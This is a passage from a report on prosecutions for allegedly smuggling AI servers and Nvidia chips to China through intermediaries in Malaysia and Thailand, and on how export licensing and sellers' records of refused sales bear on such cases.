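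In a second case, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million in servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. The company, Earthmade Computer, allegedly shipped the servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and they then allegedly went on to China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) dates the case to 1 October 2026 and describes export-control, smuggling and money-laundering counts across this and three similar prosecutions.

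Both routes include a stop in Southeast Asia that would have looked like an ordinary first delivery in the export filing. Since 19 November, a new shipment to a Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur has needed a license. BIS would therefore see the buyer's name before the servers left, but that would help only if it could tell a false buyer from a real one.

In late March 2026, prosecutors also charged two US citizens and a Hong Kong national with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. These charges, too, were allegations when prosecutors announced them. Nvidia told CRN that the accused "failed to clear our diligence process" and received no chips from it. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but the case illustrates why an honest seller has reason to keep its notes on a sale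 it refused. The refusal protects the seller, and the notes may be evidence of a conspiracy that the buyer later pursued with someone else.
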